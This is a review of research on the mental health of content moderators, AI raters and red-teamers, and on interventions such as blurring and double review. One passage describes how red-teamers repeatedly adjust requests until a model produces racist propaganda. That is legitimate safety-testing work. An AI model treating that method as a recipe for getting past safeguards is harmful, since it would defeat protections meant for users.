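The first of two studies in *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two thirds had reviewed images or accounts of child abuse. On average, they had 13 unwanted memories of their work in two weeks. On standard questionnaires, 26% reached the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48.5% reached the cutoff for depression.

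The second study, done around Seattle, compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labelled data or gave technical support and did not expect to see disturbing material. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. Everyone filled in the questionnaires, and trained interviewers then assessed them for psychiatric disorders.

| | Moderators (19) | Comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
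| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 person | 0 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 people | 0 |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

On the questionnaires, the differences in PTSD and depression were small enough to be due to chance. With only 19 moderators, the 26% PTSD rate is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 51%.

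Five moderators passed the PTSD cutoff, but interviewers diagnosed the disorder in only one moderator in the whole group. Questionnaires like this one are screening tools and flag many people who don't have the illness. This one also covered trauma from any part of a person's life. If the same one-in-five ratio held for the 43 people who passed the cutoff in the international survey, about 5% of that sample would have PTSD. Five people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap shows how much the PTSD rate depends on whether it is measured by questionnaire or interview.

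The interviewers also rated the severity of each person's PTSD symptoms. Moderators scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the comparison workers, a very large difference by the usual standards, but the gap in points was modest. On a scale from 0 to 80, moderators averaged 5.6 and none scored above 16, while the comparison workers averaged 0.04.

That 0.04 comes largely from how the interview worked. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified through their jobs, but only one comparison worker did, so the other 25 counted as zero. Yet about two thirds of the comparison workers had reported a qualifying trauma on the questionnaire, so some of them may have had symptoms that the interviewers never rated. The 1.5 therefore comes from comparing moderators' mild symptoms with a group in which almost nobody could score above zero.

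Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely as comparison workers to have a current mood disorder. That figure is based on three cases among the 19 moderators and none among the 26 comparison workers. If three cases were distributed at random among the 45 people, there would be about a 7% chance that all three were moderators. More moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives (11 of 19, against 7 of 26), but some of those episodes may have come before the job.

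Three months later, the differences in depression and physical symptoms were no longer clear. By then, the moderators reported more unwanted memories of their work than the other group, 11 in two weeks compared with 4. The two groups had not differed on this at the start.

Gauthier and colleagues compare their questionnaire results with rates of disorder in the general population, which run up to about 8% for PTSD and 10% for depression. Moderators look far worse than the general population, but so do the comparison workers, 31% of whom scored above the depression cutoff. One moderator in 19 had a PTSD diagnosis, or about 5%, which is within the general population's range.

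### Why the surveys disagree

Two other surveys used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week. Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators at one international entertainment company and found that about 24% had at least moderate distress. In Spence's earlier online survey, the figure was 35%.

People who feel damaged by their work have more reason to answer a survey about it, which may have raised the online figure. This is less of a problem for the company survey, because 160 of roughly 200 moderators took part. The rate of distress would be about 20% if the 40 who did not answer were all well, and about 40% if they were all distressed. The company survey may have a different bias, because a company that invites researchers in may treat its moderators better than most. Colleagues also passed on the link to the survey, so some moderators may have been careful about what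 they wrote.

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of distress, from a survey of 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 at the company Spence and DeMarco studied. About 55% were in the two most severe bands, which start at a score of about 20. The 24% at the entertainment company also includes people with moderate scores, so comparing the same bands would show a wider gap.

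The averages hide large differences within the African sample.

| Group | People | In the two most severe bands |
|---|---|---|
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 32% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 47% |
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 78% |

Only 38% of the sample still worked as moderators. Abdelkadir and colleagues left out current Meta moderators because the company had moved the work to a secret site, where taking part might have drawn their employer's attention. It is fairer to compare only current staff in both groups. The current TikTok moderators averaged 17.2, which is still well above 10.7 but narrows the gap by more than 40%.

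Recruitment probably explains some of the rest. Abdelkadir and colleagues distributed their survey through moderators' online groups, which people with a grievance are more likely to join. But they say most African moderators belong to union groups that helped with recruitment, which would make the sample less unusual than it sounds.

They interpret the higher distress of former moderators as evidence of lasting harm. That may be right, but the moderators who suffer most may also be the first to leave, and losing the job can itself cause distress. Former moderators who had found other work scored about 4 points lower on distress than those who hadn't, although distress can also keep someone from finding work. If the worst affected do leave early, surveys of current staff miss them and understate the harm.

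### Does the material cause the distress?

None of these studies assessed people before they became moderators. Unhappy people may be more likely to take the job, or to have no better option. Gauthier and colleagues say that their research does not show that moderation causes mental illness.

If distressing content harms moderators, those who see more of it should be worse off, so researchers look for a dose effect. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw such content daily had more secondary trauma and scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But moderators with weekly or monthly exposure were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often, so distress did not rise steadily with exposure.

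In the African survey, each step up a seven-point scale of exposure, from "rarely" to "multiple times a day", was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, which implies a difference of 5.4 points between the bottom and the top. Abdelkadir and colleagues adjusted for several other factors, including whether people took drugs or medication for their mental health. Since taking medication is partly a result of distress, adjusting for it may have hidden some of the effect of exposure. Longer service was associated with lower wellbeing but not reliably with more distress.

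Both surveys asked how often moderators saw distressing content, but what counts as distressing depends partly on the moderator. Someone who is already depressed may find more posts upsetting and so report more exposure. The dose effect would then appear even if the material did no harm.

Gauthier and colleagues asked a somewhat more objective question, how many hours a day people spent sorting potentially distressing material. Hours did not predict PTSD or depression in either sample. However, most moderators in the study spent about four hours a day or less on such material, probably because employers limit it. With so little variation, even a real effect would be hard to find.

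Differences between the surveys are consistent with a dose effect, in which more exposure causes more distress. About two thirds of the African moderators saw distressing content several times a day, while 29% of those at the entertainment company saw it daily. The African moderators were far more distressed, but they also worked under very different conditions, so exposure may not be the reason.

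Evidence from other jobs makes it plausible that the material affects reviewers' mental health. Gauthier and colleagues cite a review that links traumatic exposure at work to PTSD across occupations. They also cite research suggesting that learning about someone else's trauma does less lasting damage than being in danger oneself, and that only a small minority of people develop PTSD after a traumatic event. Outside the surveys, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in Barcelona, a moderator diagnosed with PTSD. This single case shows that moderators can develop the disorder, but not how often they do.

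Some people also do better as moderators than in their previous job. At Spence and DeMarco's company, 89 moderators had moved from customer support, and half of them said the move had improved their wellbeing. Customer support can be miserable work, and moderators who had fared badly might already have left, but the result suggests that the average moderator's wellbeing at that company was not steadily declining.

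A stronger study would assess new recruits before their first shift and follow them for a year or more. Companies already decide which moderators review violent content and which review spam. If a company made some of those assignments at random, among volunteers who had agreed to either, later differences between the two groups would be good evidence of how violent content affects moderators. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* has the longest follow-up so far, at 18 months, but the moderators it tracked used a psychological support programme throughout, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the work.

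### Stress, coping and the workplace

In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, the best predictor of PTSD and depression was how often people had thoughts such as "I'm a loser" or felt that the world was against them. In the international survey, the standardised coefficient (a measure similar to a correlation, where 0 means no relationship) was 0.67 for PTSD and 0.74 for depression.

Those numbers are less informative than they look, because thoughts like these are close to being symptoms of depression. Questionnaires about the two will correlate whatever the cause. Avoidant coping, which includes drinking to cope and giving up on coping, has the same problem. It predicted worse mental health in Gauthier and colleagues' samples and at Spence and DeMarco's company, but it may be either a cause or a result of depression.

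Negative thoughts and avoidant coping at the start of the study predicted PTSD and depression three months later, but the published models do not adjust for how ill people already were. Someone who was depressed at the start would probably have had negative thoughts then and still have been depressed three months later, and that alone would produce the result.

A poor workplace culture was also associated with more depression in both samples, but it did not predict PTSD, or depression three months later. Depressed people may judge their employers more harshly, so the evidence that bad workplaces cause depression among moderators has the same weakness as the evidence about exposure. Gauthier and colleagues are confident that the organisation matters as well as the amount of exposure. Research on other occupations supports them, but their own data can't show whether they are right.

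Interviews give a better idea of how a workplace could do harm. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 of their respondents, many of whom had moved to another country for jobs advertised as customer service or translation. Several learned what the work involved only when training began, and by then they couldn't afford to move home. Their short work permits expired while they waited for longer ones. One moderator said the sight of a police officer frightened him, because officers asked for money when he couldn't show valid papers. Without a valid permit, moderators could not take the annual trip home that their contracts promised.

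Employers also tracked how much of each hour moderators spent active on the system. One moderator would finish all 20 videos in the queue, then refresh the empty page for the rest of the hour to be counted as active. Others said their managers found out what they had told the company's counsellors.

None of this involves graphic content, though it can make graphic content harder to bear. Secrecy agreements are an example. Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 people who reviewed child abuse material for *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (2023). The moderators relied heavily on colleagues because they were unsure what they were allowed to tell anyone else and did not want to upset friends and family. A moderator who can't talk at home has no one to confide in if the office is hostile. In Gauthier and colleagues' international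 sample, people who had discussed their job with fewer others had more severe symptoms of both PTSD and depression, though withdrawing from others is also a symptom of both.

The African survey's statistical analysis did not include permits, pay or surveillance, so it did not test whether they raise distress. The evidence that they do comes from the 15 interviews. It is plausible, since fear of arrest and unpaid rent would distress people in any job. It is still unknown how much of the gap between African moderators and others comes from these conditions and how much from heavier exposure or recruitment.

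### The Kenyan court cases

Many of the former Meta moderators in Africa worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm that Facebook hired in 2019 to moderate posts from sub-Saharan Africa. Sama recruited people from across the region and brought them to Nairobi. One recruit, a former university science teacher, began to see friends' faces within weeks of starting, according to Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*.

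The lawsuits began in 2022, when former moderator Daniel Motaung accused Meta and Sama of exploitation and of blocking a union. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* also mentions a group of 185 former moderators in its account of the legal fight. WHIO, an American broadcaster, reports that former moderators accused the companies of low pay and too little mental health support. In another case, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each, over alleged trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

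In December 2024 the Guardian reported that doctors had diagnosed more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya with severe PTSD from graphic content (quoted in Abdelkadir et al.). A diagnosis is much stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire score, and 140 severe cases are a serious harm whatever the rate among moderators in general. But the people who came forward were not a random sample, and many former Meta moderators were suing at the time, so the figure can't show how common severe PTSD is among moderators.

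Interviewers in Seattle, by contrast, found one case among 19 moderators, but the two results are compatible. Most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and the study would not have included people who were too ill to work. The two groups probably differed in nearly everything that might matter, including what they watched and whether they could afford to quit.

Sama, a Meta contractor, had stopped moderating content for Meta but still labelled data for its AI. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract with Sama, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies (HapaKenya, 2026). In November, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and blamed the lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

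The liquidation makes Meta's own responsibility more important, because a company with no assets can't pay much compensation. The central dispute, Ngugi (2026) writes in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, is whether Meta must answer for the welfare of moderators it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on African technology, wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

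A Spanish court has ruled that a moderator's mental illness came from work, as Spence and DeMarco note. In the United States, Meta settled a similar claim in 2020 for $52 million, so no court decided what had made the workers ill. The Spanish ruling applies a legal standard of proof to a single case, so it doesn't show how common the illness is.

### Are AI workers at risk in the same way?

Some AI workers did almost the same job as moderators for the same employer. OpenAI sent Sama descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and Sama's workers in Kenya labelled them to help make ChatGPT safer. Like moderators, they read one item after another and put each into a category. Hellerstein reported that by 2023, people who had worked on ChatGPT were protesting alongside moderators for Meta and TikTok.

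The main difference between raters of AI outputs and content moderators is that raters read text, while moderators often watch videos. Text may be easier to forget, but Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who habitually picture things in their minds had somewhat more severe PTSD symptoms. Raters with the same habit may find a written description almost as hard to forget as a video. AI models now also produce images and video, so raters who check those outputs lose whatever protection text gave them.

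Much other AI work involves nothing disturbing. A rater who compares two recipes or a developer who approves an agent's commands has little reason to develop trauma symptoms. The Seattle comparison group offers some support for this. It included data labellers, and only one of its 26 members had encountered potentially traumatic material at work. The group had fewer physical symptoms than the moderators, and none of its members had a current mood disorder.

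The study does not show that ordinary labelling is harmless. It reported labellers and technical support staff as a single group. Half of that group had moderate or severe physical symptoms, and hazardous drinking was more common among them than among the moderators. Most were also paid far more than the American data workers in the union survey. If insecure work harms moderators, it could also harm raters who never see anything violent.

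The best prediction is that reviewers' risk of trauma depends on the material they see, while their risk of ordinary stress and depression also depends on their working conditions. Safety raters who read violent or sexual answers all day should have problems similar to those of moderators, and other raters should have fewer. Testing this would require a survey that groups raters by what they see, preferably with clinical interviews.

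Red-teamers see the same kinds of material as moderators, but they also have to come up with it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the work harmful in an additional way. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to imitate a white supremacist and keep adjusting the request until the model produces the propaganda, then record the result and start again.

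The argument depends on the idea of moral injury, which means lasting guilt or shame after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest beliefs. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence the veterans had seen. They also cite cases of actors who played patients for medical students and later developed similar symptoms themselves.

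Pendse and colleagues use a virtual reality experiment to defend comparing red-teamers with soldiers, even though red-teamers know that nobody gets hurt. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she made mistakes in a memory test, and they showed signs of real stress although they knew she did not exist. The stress was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, which is how most red-teamers communicate with a model. The experiment also measured stress only during a short task, so it does not show that red-teaming can cause months of illness.

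Red-teamers' own accounts are more direct evidence. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who tested models themselves, wrote in the Boston Globe that they expected to remember an image of a dead face "for way too long". In interviews that Pendse and colleagues cite, red-teamers described nightmares, guilt and constant alertness. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Gaining skill usually has the opposite effect, and this pattern fits moral injury better than exposure alone.

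Not all red-teamers have this experience. When Anthropic measured wellbeing in one of its early red-teaming projects, participants felt positive about the tasks. Red-teamers also have more control than moderators, because they choose what to ask and have some idea of what is coming. The moderators whom Spence and colleagues interviewed valued that kind of control. Red-teamers can lose it when their pay depends on the model's answers, as happened to the Outlier workers who earned nothing if the model gave no bad answer.

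Pendse and colleagues do not estimate how many red-teamers become ill, and Gauthier and colleagues extend their own findings to red-teaming only by analogy. A survey of red-teamers could not reuse the questionnaires from the moderator studies unchanged. PTSD questionnaires start from a traumatic event, and a person who feels ashamed of having written 300 requests for abuse material may not think of any single event to report.

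## Which measures have protected reviewers?

The most direct way to protect reviewers is to show them less harmful material. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) reports that in May 2019 Facebook announced controls that let moderators blur images and video and mute the sound. Researchers have since tested blurring, softened text, mental exercises and training programmes. Reviewers often say these measures help, but the better-controlled experiments have mostly found no improvement in mood.

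### Greyscale and blur

In 2019 two Google employees, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, ran the first test on the company's own moderators and live queues. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* describes how moderators reviewed images as usual for two weeks, then in greyscale (76 people) or blurred (37 people) for another two. At the end of each period, the moderators rated their positive feelings, such as excitement, and negative ones, such as fear.

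Moderators' positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which they found frustrating. Negative feelings did not change in either group, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest change. Moderators still caught the most violent images in greyscale. No group worked with unaltered images throughout, so a milder batch of posts in the second fortnight could also explain the greyscale group's better mood.

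Das and colleagues compared six ways of showing images to crowd workers, who each judged nine images, three of them violent and three sexual. One group saw the originals, and two groups saw them with a fixed blur, one medium and one strong. The other three groups started with the strong blur but could lift it, one group with a slider, one by clicking on parts of the image and one by hovering the mouse over them.

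The fixed blur reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at full strength. Workers who could lift the blur were about as accurate as those who saw the originals, and no slower.

The effects on wellbeing were less consistent. When Das and colleagues asked participants how this job would make them feel, 18% of the hover group expected to feel emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. But 51% of the click group did, perhaps because they had to click so often. The slider raised positive feelings, but none of the three blurs that participants could lift reduced negative ones.

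The percentages imply that only 38 people answered in the hover group and 30 in the group without blur. A prediction made after viewing nine pictures is also weak evidence about a year of work. Google's moderators could see the original by hovering over a blurred image, but the blur still irritated them. Lifting a blur nine times is probably much less annoying than lifting it hundreds of times a day.

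A larger experiment found no benefit from greyscale or blur. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 crowd workers to see the same 32 images in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Most of the images were disturbing, and participants decided whether each one broke rules modelled on Facebook's. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. Participants then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. The blur group reported the most unwanted memories, although the difference could be due to chance.

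Moderators can usually choose whether to blur an image, so Lewitzka and colleagues let another 365 people pick their format. Seventy percent chose the original images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. The 110 who chose greyscale or blur felt no better afterwards than those who saw the originals and found their unwanted memories somewhat more distressing, though they may have been more sensitive to begin with. Yet 68% of those who chose greyscale said it had softened the impact, so surveys that ask moderators whether a tool helps may overstate its effect.

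Accuracy barely differed between formats. Each group recognised an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of the 14 clearest violations. However, Lewitzka and colleagues had already excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14 or wrongly flagged a plainly harmless image. If blurring caused serious errors, these exclusions would have hidden many of them.

The researchers also kept the blur light enough for people to recognise what they were seeing, which may be why it did so little for mood. The strong fixed blur in the earlier experiment had made people much less accurate. The session took about 35 minutes and few participants had ever worked as moderators, so blurring might still help moderators over months of real work.

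Some changes to how reviewers watch video look more promising. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (2024) tested six techniques and found two that reduced negative emotions: making the footage look like a cartoon, and showing pleasant videos between the ones under review.

### Softening the words

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to text. The software covers the words that name the target of a hateful comment and replaces insults with milder wording. In a comment that blames women for Korea's "downfall", for example, it puts a grey box over "women" and changes "downfall" to "embarrassing moment".

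Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each moderated 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original text with targets and insults marked. The other three groups saw comments with the target covered, with the insults softened, or with both changes and the option to click for the original words. The table's figures for wrongly deleted comments are calculated from the study's accuracy and miss rates.

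| What people saw | Hateful comments missed | Acceptable comments deleted | Accuracy | Average time | Mood afterwards (−24 to +24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 38% | 4% | 79% | 18 min | 2.0 |
| Target covered | 46% | 4% | 75% | 18 min | 2.7 |
| Insults softened | 33% | 7% | 80% | 26 min | 0.2 |
| Both changes, originals on request | 29% | 13% | 79% | 25 min | −0.3 |

Mood started between 10 and 12 in every group and fell sharply whatever people saw. Tiredness rose in all four groups, with no reliable difference between them. People who saw modified text rated the hateful comments as less severe, at about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9. Three quarters of those who saw softened insults felt that the softening had protected them.

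People who saw softened insults took 44% longer, and many tried to work out what the original had said. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time may have cancelled out the benefit of softening. A company with fixed daily targets would have to lower them, or its moderators would have less time for hard cases.

The groups had similar accuracy scores but made different mistakes. The group that could reveal the originals missed the fewest hateful comments but deleted about three times as many acceptable ones as the group that saw the original text. One participant who saw only softened insults explained that she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment. With 20 people per group, the differences in accuracy and misses could all be due to chance, so the study also can't rule out that covering the target causes more misses.

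### Mental exercises and pleasant breaks

A guide from the Dart Centre for Journalism and Trauma advises people who handle traumatic images to picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested this advice in *No Evidence of Protection*, using 202 crowd workers and 32 such images. They told a randomly chosen half to imagine a thick pane in front of each image and reminded them three times. On a scale from 6 to 24, anxiety rose from about 9 to 14 in both groups. Both groups also had nine or ten unwanted memories in the five minutes after the task. The main measures did not include accuracy.

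The memories were less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive in the group that imagined the glass. McDonough and colleagues compared eight such qualities, so one or two might differ by chance, but the differences in vividness and unwantedness would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The exercise may therefore have weakened the memories slightly without making people less upset. McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending it, partly because it could give people a false sense of protection. The 40 people who thought the glass had helped them became more anxious during the task than the 60 who did not.

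The glass also did not make people feel further away from the images. Mental distancing has reduced distress in many other experiments, so other forms of it may still help moderators.

Pleasant pictures during breaks have had mixed results. *Awe versus aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested photographs of baby animals and landscapes on more than 300 experienced moderators, who judged 200 invented text posts. The pictures did little or no good, and according to McDonough and colleagues, they increased stress. Moderators who had done the job longer felt worse.

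The pleasant videos in the 2024 study worked better, but Park and colleagues say its participants were labeling videos of car accidents. The participants came from an online crowdsourcing experiment and two controlled studies, so most had probably seen far less disturbing material than the experienced moderators. Videos that briefly improve a newcomer's mood may not help someone who has done the job for years.

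### Resilience training and company support

TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, gives its moderators paid time during their shifts for sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system and managing inner speech. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed 311 of them through four rounds of surveys over 18 months. All six authors worked for TaskUs, although they had no role in delivering the sessions. The study had no comparison group of moderators who went without the training.

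Secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, which counts as low. Among the 131 moderators who completed a third survey, burnout rose by about one point, and resilience, which the programme aims to build, fell by about one point. The study did not measure accuracy.

The researchers call the stable trauma scores a critical finding that underlines the programme's protective effect, but accept that they cannot prove the programme kept the scores stable. The scores might have stayed the same without any training. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk before hiring, which could keep the scores low. The first survey came about two months into the job on average, so it would have missed any earlier harm.

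The other 180 moderators did not complete a third survey because they had left, declined to answer or not yet worked long enough. The published averages imply that these 180 averaged 19.4 for burnout at the second survey, compared with 17.7 for those who later completed the third. We would expect this gap if the most exhausted moderators were the most likely to leave. Average perceived stress also rose, from 12 (low) among the newest moderators to 15 (moderate) among the longest-serving. No one answered the stress questions in both the first and third surveys, so the study could not measure how any individual's stress had changed over the full period.

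The researchers argue that leaving one group untrained would be unethical, because moderators are known to be at risk. TaskUs could have avoided this problem by introducing the new version of the programme to its offices at different times, in random order. Moderators still waiting would have kept the older version, so no one would have gone without support.

Lewitzka and colleagues cite surveys in which moderators' access to company support, and its usefulness to them, varied widely. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and red-teamers and interviewed 22. They list failures of workplace support among the main challenges these workers face. More than three quarters of the survey respondents were full-time employees, so the results may not reflect freelancers' experience.

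Support also has to be confidential. Some African moderators said that their managers found out what they had told counsellors, and more counselling hours would not help with that.

### Limits, rotation and peer support

Employers can also limit how long each person spends on disturbing material. Park and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after every 50 minutes of review, or about an hour of breaks in an eight-hour shift. They do not present this schedule as tested, and they call for research on how long and how frequent breaks should be.

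Rotating moderators between queues reduces each person's exposure but not necessarily the total harm. If a company has 40 hours of violent video to review each day, ten moderators would watch four hours each and twenty would watch two. If harm rises in proportion to the hours watched, using twenty moderators spreads the same amount of harm over more people. It reduces the total only if the third and fourth hours do more damage than the first two.

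Surveys of moderators offer only mixed support for the assumption that limiting exposure protects them. Daily exposure was associated with more distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey, but daily hours did not predict illness in Gauthier and colleagues' study. Neither study tested what happens when an employer changes the limit on exposure.

Reviewing milder content may not feel like a rest. Park and colleagues cite research in which commercial moderators often preferred a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, which took more time and thought.

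The evidence for peer support is similarly indirect. Interviewees told Spence and colleagues that they relied on their coworkers. This is a good reason to let people talk at work, but it does not show how much an organised peer-support scheme would improve their health.

### What carries over to raters and red-teamers

A blur that raters can lift is the easiest measure to adopt for checking AI-generated images, because it did not reduce accuracy in the crowdsourced test. Softened text could also work when raters only have to sort outputs into broad categories, since someone deciding whether a story contains torture does not need to read every detail.

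Covering words would work badly when raters need those words to judge the text. In the *HateBuffer* study, participants who could not see the target struggled to tell hatred from fair comment, since calling someone incompetent may be reasonable if the person is a politician. They also kept some comments that they later wanted to delete, because the covered word was a slur. Similarly, a rater who has to judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work must read them.

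Softening text before review causes another problem in preference labelling, because the rater compares the softened answers but the developer trains the reward model on the originals. A rater could choose an insulting answer because the software had made it polite, and the reward model would then learn to favour the insult. Park and colleagues describe a related problem with appeals, where a moderator would judge the modified text while the user defended the original.

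Software can also remove some outputs before a rater sees them. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that software could flag obvious violations so that people can concentrate on cases that need judgement. They do not test the idea, and its effect on raters would depend on what employers do with the time saved.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are disturbing, and software removes 60 of those along with 700 harmless ones. A rater then has 240 outputs to read, 40 of them disturbing. If the employer adds no more work, the rater sees 60% fewer disturbing outputs. If the employer refills the queue to 1,000 with outputs filtered the same way, the rater sees about 167 disturbing outputs, two thirds more than without the software.

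Red-teamers are harder to shield because covering text on a screen can't hide a request they wrote themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could turn one expert's prompt into many variations, so red-teamers would have to imitate an abuser less often. They also propose training material that gradually becomes more severe. Pendse and colleagues draw on how actors, therapists and conflict photographers cope with similar demands. These proposals are untested. Even with software to write the variations, a red-teamer would still have to write the first request and read any answers the software could not classify.

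## Which review designs have reduced mistakes?

An employer can reduce mistakes by having several people review each item, but how much this helps depends on how the employer combines their verdicts. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. Suppose their mistakes are also independent, so one person's miss doesn't make the next person any more likely to miss the same item.

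| When the employer acts on an item | Bad items missed | Acceptable items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer flags it | 30% | 5% |
| At least two of three reviewers flag it | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| At least one of three reviewers flags it | 2.7% | 14.3% |

Assume that three reviewers work independently, and that each misses 30% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. A majority vote misses a bad item if exactly two reviewers miss it (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%) or if all three do (0.3³ = 2.7%). Acting on any single flag misses only the items that all three miss, but any one reviewer can then cause a false alarm. In a queue of 10,000 items with 100 bad ones, the single-flag rule would catch 97 bad items and flag 1,412 acceptable ones, while a majority vote would catch 78 and flag 72.

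Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose a fifth of the bad items are disguised well enough that everyone misses them, and each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. If any single flag is enough to act on, three reviewers together miss 20.2% of the bad items, compared with 2.7% if their mistakes were independent. Adding more reviewers could not bring that figure below 20%.

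Showing people the same thing twice can help tell random misses from predictable ones. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times is the square of the chance of missing it once. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched for up to two letter Ts in displays that each appeared twice. When both Ts were easy to see, people missed a T both times in 4.8% of the displays, which fits random error. When one T was faint, that rose to 17.8%. A second look helps when someone's attention lapsed, but much less when the target is hard to see.

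### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides the largest tests of a second reviewer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's decision. The second reader raised cancers found from 616 to 698 and false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. Each additional cancer took about 1,200 extra readings to find and came with about six more false alarms.

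Other screening data show how far radiologists' misses overlap. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* estimates that single readers missed 36.1% of cancers and that pairs who discussed their disagreements missed 31.4%. If the misses had been independent and every correct flag had survived the discussion, pairs would have missed only 13%. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a second reader cut misses much more, from 12.2% to 5.2%, but the rate would have fallen to 1.5% if the misses had been independent. Some of the overlap may come from cancers that doctors later counted as missed but that no one could have seen.

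Letting the second reader see the first verdict adds another source of shared error. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million screenings in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, second readers who could see this agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, knowing this made no difference to the second reader's decision.

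Screening centres that hid the first reader's verdict from the second recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. But their first readers, who had no earlier verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women than first readers elsewhere, so part of the difference came from other differences between the centres. Hiding the first verdict takes almost no effort, though, so even a small benefit would justify doing it for moderators and raters.

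### When most people miss the same items

Adding reviewers can even lead to more missed cases. A majority vote amplifies whatever most people do, so it helps only if each person is right more than half the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, by Epping and colleagues, shows this with students who sorted images of white blood cells into normal and cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. If every student had the same 48.9% chance of catching each cancerous cell, a majority vote of seven students would miss 52.4%. Misses also rose in the actual data as the group grew from one student to seven. Voting reduced misses when 25% or more of the cells were cancerous.

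The students got no feedback during the main task. In some experiments, a lack of feedback makes people flag more as targets become rare. These students probably became stricter because the researchers told them before each block how many cells would be cancerous.

Epping and colleagues then tested possible remedies in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants each labelled at least 200 images of the same kinds of cell. A third of the images were test items, and the app revealed the right answer after each one. The rest came without feedback, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Either 20% or 50% of a group's test items showed cancerous cells, and its members gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

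When 20% of the test items were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the ordinary images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal ones. When half the test items were cancerous, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The overall share of cancerous cells people saw rose only from 20% to 30%. The feedback probably mattered too, since it now told people that a cell was cancerous as often as it told them a cell was normal.

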